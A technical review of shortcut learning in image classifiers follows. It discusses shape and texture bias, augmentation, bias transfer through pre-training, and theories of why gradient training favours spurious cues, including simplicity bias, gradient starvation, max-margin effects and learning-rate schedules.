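Some networks learn from unlabelled images by solving an artificial task. Hermann and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of several such networks and retrained the remaining layers on ImageNet labels. SimCLR, which learns to match two altered versions of the same picture, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network trained on labels with SimCLR's augmentation reached 40.4%, which suggests that SimCLR's higher shape bias comes from its augmentation rather than its objective.

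The objective matters in other cases. Some networks were trained to predict an image's orientation, a task where a texture that looks the same from every side is no help. Their shape bias was 32.3% with ResNet-50 and 47.0% with AlexNet, compared with 29.8% for the ordinary AlexNet.

Architecture mattered less than augmentation. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local attention, which weighs nearby positions by their content, lowered shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks modelled on the visual system of primates had shape biases ranging from 14.9% to 36.7%. Across 16 successful ImageNet architectures, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. In the table, however, the recipes with the highest shape bias are the least accurate, so accuracy on ordinary images does not determine which cue a network relies on.

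### Learning rate and weight decay

The *Supplementary Material for "The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias"* reports a further experiment that varied the learning rate η and the weight decay λ. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the product ηλ determines how fast it shrinks the weights. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on 16 broad ImageNet classes with 1,000 images each, for 40,000 steps at a batch size of 256, and averaged three runs per combination.

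Accuracy on the 16 classes depended on the product ηλ and hardly at all on the learning rate itself. The learning rate did affect which cue the networks used: they classified images by shape most often at the highest rate that still trained reliably, and by texture most often at the lowest rate. Shape bias ranged from roughly 15% to 30% across the grid. Someone who tunes these settings for accuracy alone could therefore change which cues the network uses without noticing.

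The supplement's hypothesis is that a higher learning rate adds minibatch noise to training, and that this may act like noise added to the images. The experiment did not test this, because the batch size never changed and every increase in SGD noise came with larger steps. The systematic shift that Smith and colleagues describe also grows with the learning rate, and might explain the result on its own. Training also makes less progress in 40,000 steps at low learning rates, which may matter because longer training raised shape bias in the augmentation experiments.

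The analogy between pixel noise and SGD noise may not hold. Pixel noise especially hides fine detail, whereas SGD noise disturbs the weights most in the directions where single-image gradients vary most, and those directions may not correspond to texture.

The supplement includes an incidental comparison of batch sizes, in which AlexNet had a shape bias of 28.2% with batches of 64 and 26.9% with batches of 256. This is weak evidence about the effect of training noise, because practitioners commonly raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which would leave the noise about the same.

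### Stylised images and robustness

A more drastic augmentation repaints each training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This keeps the object's outline but changes its texture, so texture no longer predicts the class. Geirhos and colleagues introduced these stylised images and found that training on them made networks more shape-biased and more robust to corruptions such as noise and blur. The result suggested that shape bias causes robustness.

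Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the effect of shape bias from robustness to corruption. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, using photographs, stylised photographs or edge maps (line drawings that a program extracts from the photographs). Every network except the one trained only on photographs had a second stage of training, which mixed its special images with ordinary ones. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs. The table gives their answers on 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those answers, and their mean accuracy under 15 kinds of corruption.

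| Training images | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy under corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

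Mummadi and colleagues describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs. It classified more images by shape, and it lost more accuracy when they shuffled the image in a 4 by 4 grid. But it also classified more images by texture, so it is less shape-biased by the usual measure, which is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers. Their conclusion that shape bias does not explain robustness holds either way, because edge maps raised shape bias far above that of the ordinary network without improving robustness, and the most robust network had only a moderate shape bias. They attribute the benefit of stylising to the variety of images that still resemble photographs, with shape bias as a by-product.

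In another experiment that supports this, they took the network trained on photographs and adjusted only the scaling and shifting in its normalisation layers, which keep activations in a standard range. After adjustment on blurred images, accuracy under blur rose from 43% to 77%. After adjustment on stylised images, the network named the shape in 130 of 400 cue-conflict images, up from 63. The network apparently already had features useful under blur and features for shape but gave them little weight, much as Hermann and colleagues' results with linear classifiers had suggested for shape.

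Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared shape bias with accuracy in 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Networks with higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. Higher shape bias also did not always make networks more robust to image corruption. The original training recipe gave a shape bias of 21% and an accuracy of 41.1% on corrupted images. A network trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, but its accuracy on corrupted images was slightly lower, at 39.8%. A modern recipe reached 50.0% with a shape bias of 17%.

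A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe can depend less on any one cue in a suppression test and still classify mostly by texture when texture and shape conflict.

Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias did correlate moderately with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and similar images, whose textures differ from those of photographs. Adversarial training uses images with small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. Networks trained this way resisted such changes best at a shape bias of around 50%, and less well above or below that. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that these networks were very similar to one another, so the pattern might come from the strength of the attack used in training.

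Later work still does not show that increasing shape bias itself makes classifiers more robust. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that pre-training with object silhouettes raises shape bias, and links this to better performance on unfamiliar images. But silhouettes, like stylised images, change more than shape bias. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two added loss terms meant to favour shape. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 68.3% to 68.6% with one and 69.1% with the other. The study did not measure shape bias, so even these small gains may have another cause.

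### Cue use during training

A network's preference for particular cues also changes during training. In the ImageNet runs in the supplement, networks chose the class matching the texture most often very early in training, and less often as it continued. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) measured the preference for shape over colour in 15 networks that differed only in their random seed. This preference fluctuated strongly within each run and differed between runs, although the networks were about equally accurate. A single measurement at the end of one run can therefore give a misleading picture of which cues a network prefers.

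Wrong labels in the training data might also affect which cue a classifier uses. In *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) took a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet and trained it on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels changed at random. Under these conditions, the test error falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The researchers estimated the proportion of neurons in the last convolutional layer that encode shape, rather than using the model's answers to cue-conflict images. A neuron counts as encoding shape if it responds similarly to images with the same shape but different textures.

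Shape bias and test error fell together until epoch 12 (a correlation of 0.90), then rose together until epoch 41 (0.77). Texture bias moved in the opposite direction in both periods. From epoch 41 to epoch 1,000, shape bias and test error were not correlated. The rise in shape bias as test error increased might suggest that fitting the wrong labels makes the network rely more on shape.

The other experiments make that reading doubtful. With no wrong labels, the test error had only one descent, but shape and texture bias still reversed direction. With 60% wrong labels, the correlation with shape bias changed sign, to −0.56, and with a different architecture, MobileNetV2, it was −0.51. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the paper's text gives −0.69 but a table gives 0.13. The paper's summary score uses absolute values, which hides these changes of sign. The paper is reasonable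 evidence that cue use and test error can change at the same time, but not that label noise favours either cue. More label noise did seem to delay the start of the fall in texture bias.

### What pre-training removes and brings in

Pre-training changes the weights a network starts with. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tested its effect on pictures of dogs and cats in which the animal's colour was correlated with the label. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on colour, while one pre-trained on ImageNet relied more on species. This case favours pre-training, because ImageNet contains many dogs and cats and the network had already learned to distinguish them.

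The starting weights can also carry shortcuts of their own. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why with a linear classifier that has weights w. Each SGD step adds a multiple of a training image to the weights, so after fine-tuning (further training on the new task)

w_new = w_old + Σ cᵢxᵢ

where the xᵢ are the new training images and the cᵢ are numbers. Let u be a pattern that is orthogonal to all of these images, so that u·xᵢ = 0 for every i. Then w_new·u = w_old·u, and the classifier responds to the pattern exactly as before. The new data never penalise the old shortcut because they never contain it.

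Deep networks can retain cues from pre-training after fine-tuning. ImageNet classifiers associate a yellow circle with tennis balls and a chain-like pattern with chain-link fences. CIFAR-10 has neither class. Laying these patterns over CIFAR-10 test images still changed the predictions of networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, but not those of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. On Waterbirds, *ModelDiff* (2022) found that pre-training reduced reliance on the color yellow and introduced reliance on human faces.

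Whether fine-tuning can remove a shortcut learned in pre-training depends on the fine-tuning data and on how many layers are retrained. Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to ImageNet's dog pictures, then added the same square to images of every class in the fine-tuning dataset, so that it did not predict the class. This removed the shortcut when they fine-tuned the whole network, but not when they retrained only the last layer. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) also found that changes to the fine-tuning data can overcome inherited bias, often without loss of performance.

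*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) removed shortcut features from a frozen network's output before training a linear classifier on it, which raised worst-group accuracy.

Training on a larger dataset does not guarantee that a classifier will avoid shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on all the test images, an ordinary ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

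CLIP, which is trained on captioned images, lost 4.5 points of accuracy, compared with 6.1 for a vision transformer of similar size trained on ImageNet labels. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points instead of 34. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so 12 points is six cartons. The evidence of a shortcut is stronger for a version of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection of web images. The average probability this version gave to "carton" on carton images rose by 14 points. LAION also contains cartons with watermarks.

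CLIP lost 6 points on cartoons, paintings and other renditions of objects, while the ImageNet transformer lost 53. On stylised images, however, both lost about 61 points. CLIP's captioned web training data include many drawings and paintings, so this exposure may explain its smaller loss on renditions better than a general preference for shape.

### When reducing one shortcut strengthens another

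Augmentation can also move a network from one shortcut to another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset for telling city cars from country cars. In 95% of its training images, both the background and an object beside the car match the label. With CutMix augmentation, an unusual object lowered accuracy by 5 points instead of 11, but an unusual background lowered it by 45 points instead of 15.

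Their similar results on ImageNet are weaker. For example, stylised training increased the watermark's effect on the carton class from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three images.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how a method can successfully remove a shortcut and still cause new errors. In a linear model, the core feature and each shortcut add to the margin when they agree with the label and subtract from it when they do not. Suppose the core feature contributes 2, the background 1 and the object 2.5. If only the object is misleading, the margin is 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the classifier is right. Training that removes the classifier's reliance on the background lowers the margin to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the classifier is now wrong because the background no longer helps offset the object. When both shortcuts are misleading, however, the same training improves the margin from −1.5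 to −0.5. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing a shortcut can harm particular groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy.

Some of the UrbanCars results fit this account. A method that gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss, applied with labels for the object cue only, lowered accuracy from 82% to 64% on images where just the background was unusual, but raised it from 29% to 41% on images where both cues were unusual. CutMix does not fit, because it lowered accuracy on images with two unusual cues from 28% to 10%. It probably increased reliance on backgrounds directly, rather than only by removing a cue that had compensated for them.

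## Why gradient training takes the easier cue

In the Waterbirds dataset, the bird determines the label, and the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of the training images. A network could bring its training loss close to zero by recognising birds and ignoring backgrounds, yet ordinary training produces networks that use both. Since the background adds no information about the label beyond what the bird provides, the reason must be how gradient descent and the cross-entropy loss select one solution among many. Researchers disagree about what makes a cue easy and whether its advantage arises at the start or the end of training.

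### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a cue's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that cue alone. In one of their artificial datasets, each example is a list of 50 numbers, any one of which predicts the label perfectly. In the simplest coordinate, positive examples lie above 0.1 and negative ones below −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds.

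Replacing a coordinate's values with values from randomly chosen examples tests whether a trained network uses that coordinate. Randomizing the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Randomizing all the complex coordinates at once had no effect, even on the distribution of scores. The results were the same with 249 complex coordinates. The networks could learn the complex coordinates, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing.

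The domino images gave the same result. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a zero and a car in one class and a one and a truck in the other. Four architectures, including ResNet-50, relied on the digit alone, although GoogLeNet could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs.

Relying on the simple cue does not reduce accuracy if that cue is perfect. Shah and colleagues therefore built another dataset in which the simple coordinate allows at most 95% accuracy, while the complex ones, now with seven bands, still allow 100%. Small networks scored 98% to 100% on the training examples but only 94% to 95% on new ones, and randomising the simple coordinate reduced their accuracy to 50%. They had apparently used the simple cue and memorised most of the exceptions in the training data. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

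Shah and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer puts almost all its weight on the simple cue in a similar dataset. The proof covers only a small, fixed number of training steps, with batches about as large as the training set. It explains which cue the network learns first, but not why it doesn't learn the other one later.

### Gradient starvation

According to *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), once the shortcut has raised an image's margin, the image contributes very little to learning the core feature, even though it still contains that feature. With two classes, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the margin m has size 1/(1 + exp(m)), which scales the image's effect on the weights. This slope is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, about 75 times smaller.

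Their formal definition compares two cues at the end of training. Let sᵢ be the strength of cue i in the data, and zⱼ the trained network's response to cue j. Cue i starves cue j if

dzⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0

which means that strengthening one cue leaves the network responding less to the other. They prove that the stronger of two cues starves the weaker one, assuming two classes, weakly coupled cues, and a network whose output is a linear function of its weights.

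Starvation requires the network to learn the shortcut first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), which also uses a linearised network, shows that the shortcut is learned faster at the start when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature and α is the majority's share of the images. The factor 2α − 1 appears because minority images pull the shortcut's weight the other way. With a 95% majority the factor is 0.9, so the shortcut needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature to be learned faster at the start.

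Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate starvation with two crescents of points, one per class. If no straight line can separate the crescents, a network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the crescents slightly, so that a narrow gap opens between them, makes the network use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

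Spectral decoupling, a proposed remedy, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared scores, which keeps each image's margin from growing very large. On two-class Coloured MNIST with the colours mostly reversed at test time, it raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. This is weak evidence about shortcuts that compete with a perfect core feature, because colour was the better cue in training. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape predicted 75% of them, while colour predicted 80% or 90%. The researchers also tuned the method on the test environment.

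A more informative follow-up test used images that had colour but no digit. The ordinary and penalised networks both scored 9.4% on these images, so both had learned the colour rule. The penalised network had also learned shape, and its predictions usually followed shape when both cues were present.

CelebA is a fairer test, because hair colour determines the label. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy there from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The version of the penalty used there had four settings to tune.

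### Predictivity and availability

Pezeshki and colleagues define a cue's strength in a way that combines two properties. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates them into predictivity, which is how often the cue indicates the correct label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input.

Each synthetic example was a list of 100 numbers that encoded two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. Multiplying a feature by a constant makes it more available to the network without changing how well it predicts the class. Because the core feature was right only 90% of the time, even the best possible classifier relied partly on the shortcut. Shortcut bias was therefore measured as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that classifier's. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied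 more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while linear models had little.

According to a theorem about very wide networks with one hidden layer, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aᵢμᵢ, where aᵢ is the amplification of feature i and μᵢ is the distance of its class averages from zero. For example, the network is more sensitive to a feature that is right 69% of the time (μ = 0.5) than to one that is right 84% of the time (μ = 1) if the less reliable feature is amplified four times as much. The proof relies on an approximation of the network and on nearly noiseless data. The difference in sensitivity appears only in a ninth derivative, so the theorem predicts the direction of the bias better than its size.

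In images, a natural way to amplify a feature is to make it larger. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, and a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object even when it was somewhat less predictive. They then trained ResNet-18s on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird was 99% predictive of the class. The networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each made the networks better at recognising birds against the wrong background.

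Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested whether the type of cue matters once its size is taken into account. They trained ResNet-18s on pairs of simple colours, shapes and textures, then tested them on conflicting pairs. The networks relied more on cues that covered more pixels, and swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest cues reversed the preference. The networks relied less on cues that varied more within a class or looked more like another class's cue.

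Style transfer had filled the backgrounds of the original cue-conflict images with texture. When Wolff and Wolff made those backgrounds white, a ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 21% to 66%. The smaller area of texture may not explain the whole increase, because a white background also sharpens the object's outline.

The optimiser also affects how much a network relies on the easier cue, which is harmful only if that cue is the shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a label-dependent pixel to handwritten digits and compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns the two cues at more similar speeds. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant cue, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

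### Large margins and memorised exceptions

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found strong reliance on a shortcut even in a linear model. Their result differs from those of the nearly unbiased linear models above because the classes in their data do not overlap. When classes overlap, the cross-entropy loss has one best solution, and rescaling a feature only rescales its weight. But if a perfect feature separates the classes, infinitely many solutions bring the loss towards zero, and the scale of the features helps determine which one training favours.

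The data has a stable feature that always equals the label, +1 or −1, and a shortcut feature of size 10 that agrees with the label 90% of the time. The remaining 298 coordinates are random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not.

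The explanation uses a known property of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. If a linear model can classify every training example correctly, its weights keep growing during training, and the direction of the weight vector approaches that of the max-margin solution. Of all the weight vectors that give every example a margin of at least 1, this solution has the smallest sum of squared weights.

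Take a case with 20 minority images. Suppose that each has a noise vector of squared length 300, and that these vectors are orthogonal to one another and to the noise in the majority images. There are two obvious ways to give every image a margin of at least 1:

- **Stable feature only.** A weight of 1 on a feature of size 1 gives every image a margin of 1. The cost is 1² = 1.
- **Shortcut plus memorisation.** A weight of 1/10 on the shortcut gives the majority a margin of 1, at a cost of 1/100. The minority images now have a margin of −1, so each needs another 2. Adding 2/300 times an image's own noise vector, with the sign of its label, supplies (2/300) × 300 = 2. This costs (2/300)² × 300 = 4/300 per image.

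The total for the second solution is 1/100 + 20 × 4/300, or about 0.28. This is much smaller than the total for the first solution because the shortcut is large and each image's noise vector is long enough to identify the image while adding little to the total.

A mixture has an even lower objective value. The best mixture, with a value of 0.22, takes about 0.78 of the majority's margin from the shortcut and 0.22 from the stable feature. On a new minority image, these contributions give a margin of 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56. The memorised noise does not help because the new image has different noise.

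Puli and colleagues prove a general version. With high probability, the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if the minority is less than a tenth of the data, the shortcut is large enough, and there are enough noise coordinates for the size of the minority. This can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

The small case also suggests that this only partly explains the experiment. Memorisation needs smaller weights than the stable feature only up to 74 minority images. With 100, about the number in the experiment, the weight size would be 1.34 for memorisation and 1 for the stable feature. The model probably relied so heavily on the shortcut partly because it learned the shortcut faster at the start, since gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction very slowly.

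### Training for equal margins

A classifier that uses only the stable feature gives every image the same margin. Relying on the shortcut raises the majority's margins and lowers the minority's. Puli and colleagues prove that, in their linear task with fewer coordinates than examples, any classifier with equal margins on all training examples uses the stable feature alone. They therefore propose four losses that are lowest at a finite margin. One, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty proportional to the squared score. If the penalty is 0.1 times the squared score, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2 and rises beyond it. Another uses a logarithmic penalty, and the other two change the shape of the cross-entropy loss.

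The table compares their worst-group accuracy, in per cent, with that of ordinary training. It also includes two older methods, Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast, which use a first network to guess which images belong to the minority and then use those guesses to train a second one. The first two columns give results when the researchers tuned each method on validation images with known groups, and the last two when they knew only the class labels.

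| | CelebA, groups known | Waterbirds, groups known | CelebA, groups unknown | Waterbirds, groups unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 | 70.8 | 57.5 | 69.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 80.5 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 77.9 |
| Damped loss | 79.4 | 78.6 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| Reflected loss | 81.1 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 74.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 | 71.7 | 53.3 | 71.7 |
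| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 60.0 |

All four losses beat ordinary training in every column, although each figure is the average of only two runs. The gains are smaller than the earlier CelebA result suggested. Spectral decoupling improved worst-group accuracy by 43 points in Pezeshki and colleagues' comparison but by only 9 points here, though its final accuracy was nearly the same in both. The gains differ because Puli and colleagues tuned their baseline for the worst group. On CelebA, changing only the learning rate and weight decay shifted the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both make training too unstable for the margins to grow, which has an effect similar to that of their losses.

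Both theories predict that spectral decoupling works, so its success does not favour either one. Puli and colleagues defend their own theory by pointing out that the penalty also works in their linear task, where an assumption of the starvation theory does not hold. Simplicity cannot explain the preference for the shortcut in that task either, because both features are linear.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of scale more directly in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, using a similar task with a shortcut five times the size of the core feature. Whitening transforms the inputs so that they have the same variance in every direction, which removes the shortcut's advantage in size. After whitening, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than training examples. With more noise coordinates,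 whitening still helped but left more errors.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* argues that large margins are not the only cause. Its linear model has clusters of images, with majority clusters larger than minority ones, and it uses squared error, which already penalises margins above 1. If the cluster centres are orthogonal, the weight on the direction of cluster k has size

πₖrₖ / (v + πₖrₖ²)

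where πₖ is the cluster's share of the images, rₖ is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. With r = 1 and v = 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the images has a weight of 0.32 and one with 2.5% has a weight of 0.02. If v falls to 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.96, and the preference almost disappears. The two results are compatible, because Puli and colleagues' stable feature has no scatter at all. For photographs, where the same bird can look very different from one image to the next, the model with scatter seems more realistic.

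### When the core feature is harder to learn

The linear theories leave out differences in complexity between features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) includes them by making the core feature an XOR. Each input has d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the first two coordinates differ. The third coordinate, x₃, is the shortcut and equals the label in all but a minority share λ of examples. The remaining coordinates are noise. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is correlated with the label on its own, but x₃ is, so a network with small starting weights has a strong gradient towards the shortcut and a very weak one towards the XOR.

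They follow a network with one hidden layer through three phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. It lasts until each neuron's weight on the shortcut has the same sign as the neuron's output weight, so that the two reinforce each other.
- **Phase Ib** brings exponential growth of the shortcut weights. The XOR weights also grow, but the initial push on them is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end, the sign of x₃ determines practically every prediction.
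- **Phase II** takes up most of training. The majority's margins are now large, so the shortcut weights grow more slowly. Their size also suppresses the XOR weights, by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the margins increase.

The theorem is that, as d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority. This holds after about as many steps as the same network would take to learn the XOR without the shortcut.

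The theorem's conditions are restrictive. Training makes one pass over fresh data, so the network cannot memorise the exceptions as it does in Puli and colleagues' account. The minority share must shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d, and the batch size must grow faster than d(log d)⁶ divided by the square of the starting weights' scale. For d = 100, d(log d)⁶ is about 950,000, while the simulations used batches of 5,000. Despite the paper's title, the theorem therefore describes training with very little SGD noise, so it does not contradict theories such as that of Li and colleagues, in which minibatch noise favours core features.

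If the minority share stays constant, however, the shortcut weights grow past the point where the majority and minority gradients balance, then shrink again. This weakens the suppression of the XOR. In simulations with a large enough minority, several neurons began to learn the XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly, although the shortcut remained in other neurons.

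LaBonte and Muthukumar give only a simplified analysis of a single neuron for this case. In it, the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.40 for a 10% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority. A rarer minority would therefore delay the network's learning of the core feature but not prevent it.

### Where shortcuts sit in a network

If a network can learn the core feature and keep the shortcut, the two might occupy different layers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for the layers responsible for the shortcut. They divided four architectures into six blocks each and trained two versions of every network, one on clean data and one on data with a shortcut. The shortcuts were a clearly visible digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. They also trained hybrids,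 in which some blocks learned from clean images and the others from images with the shortcut. They trained all versions in parallel with the same settings.

For a ResNet-18 that began with ImageNet weights, training with the digit raised the error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 4.3% to 25.3%. No single block accounted for the increase. Training only the final layer on clean data removed about three quarters of it, so the earlier blocks still carried most of the information about the object. Training everything except the final layer on clean data removed nearly all of it. The damage apparently requires both earlier blocks that make the shortcut easy to read and a final layer that gives it too much weight.

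Across the three datasets and four architectures, training only the final layer on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the added error when the shortcut was nearly universal. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this "forgetting" of core features, but the final layer seems to underuse features that are still available. ImageNet pre-training may have helped to preserve them.

Which blocks encode a shortcut depends on the shortcut. In a small vision transformer with six blocks, the second and third accounted for 80% of the encoding when the shortcut was a digit, while the fifth accounted for 59% when it was gender. A method that retrains or freezes a fixed set of early layers would therefore work for some shortcuts but not others.

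## How the learning rate changes the order of learning

In gradient starvation, the cue that a network learns first hinders the learning of the others, so changing the order of learning could change which cue the network ends up using. Li, Wei and Ma (2020) argue in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* that the learning rate changes this order.

Practitioners usually begin training with a large learning rate and lower it later, a step known as annealing. On CIFAR-10, a network that started at a rate of 0.01 was more accurate than one that started at 0.1 for the first 60 epochs, on both training and validation images. After both rates were lowered, the network with the larger initial rate overtook the other and finished at 90.4% accuracy, against 84.9%.

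### A noisy pattern and a memorable pattern

Their theory uses artificial data with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has two halves of d numbers each. One half can hold a noisy pattern and the other a memorable pattern, and either can be blank.

The noisy pattern is a random point in d dimensions, and its label depends only on which side of a flat boundary the point lies on. A linear classifier can fit this rule, but the points vary so much in every direction along the boundary that a network needs many more than d examples to locate the boundary well.

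The memorable pattern is hard to fit with a simple classifier but has almost no variation. It points in one of three directions, z − ζ, z or z + ζ, where ζ is a very short vector. The label is +1 for z and −1 for the other two. A linear classifier cannot get all three right, because its score for z is the average of its scores for the other two. A neural network can classify all three correctly with a few suitable neurons, and it needs few examples because there are only three cases to memorise.

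In a simplified version of the argument, 20% of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the memorable one, and 60% both.

### What the network learns at each rate

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). To tell z from z + ζ, the network needs neurons that are on for one and off for the other. In the theory, ζ has length d^(−3/4), which is 0.001 for d = 10,000, so a small random change in the weights can switch such a neuron on or off.

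A large learning rate keeps making changes of that size, so the network cannot hold the necessary arrangement of neurons for long enough to learn the memorable pattern. It can still learn the noisy pattern, because the same flat boundary works whichever neurons are on. It learns this pattern from all the examples that contain it, which make up 80% of the data. After annealing, the neurons mostly stop switching. The 20% of examples that contain only the memorable pattern are then enough for the network to memorise it, and the network keeps what it had already learned.

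When the learning rate is small from the start, the random starting weights are just as large, but they hardly change during training, so the network can learn around a fixed random background. It memorises the three directions almost immediately. The examples with both patterns then have large margins and small gradients, so the network learns very little about the noisy pattern from them and has to learn it from the 20% of examples without the memorable pattern.

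In the formal theorem, this remainder is much smaller. There are d/κ² training examples for a small κ, and a share p = κ²/2 of them contain only the noisy pattern. These d/2 examples are too few to find a boundary in d dimensions. The test error after small-rate training is at least a constant times p, while the error after large-rate training is about κ times as large, up to a logarithmic factor. With κ = 0.1, only 0.5% of examples contain just the noisy pattern. Under the theorem, the two training methods can therefore have nearly equal average accuracy but differ greatly on the few examples that lack the memorable cue.

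### The planted patch

To test the idea on photographs, Li, Wei and Ma placed a 7-by-7-pixel patch in the centre of CIFAR-10 images. All ten classes shared one random base pattern. Each class had its own much fainter pattern, which the researchers added to the base in some images and subtracted in others. The patch therefore identified the class, but not through a simple linear rule.

Of the 50,000 training images, 10,000 never have a patch. Each time the network sees one of the other 40,000, it gets the patch alone with 20% probability and the photograph with the patch otherwise. So about 20% of the images it sees show only a photograph, 16% show only a patch and 64% show both.

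The researchers trained a 16-layer network, WideResNet16, for 60 epochs. One run used a learning rate of 0.004 throughout, another began at 0.1 and dropped to 0.004 at epoch 30, and a third used 0.004 with added noise. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent. Its last two columns come from separate networks trained only on images without patches.

| | Trained with patches, tested with patches | Trained with patches, tested on clean images | Trained on 10,000 clean images | Trained on 50,000 clean images |
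|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rate, then small | 95.4 | 87.6 | 76 | 90 |
| Small rate | 92.8 | 69.9 | 65 | 83 |
| Small rate with noise | 94.4 | 81.4 | – | – |

The network trained with a small learning rate recognised the patch very early, while the one trained with a large rate ignored it until the rate was annealed. On clean images, the small-rate network was almost 18 points worse.

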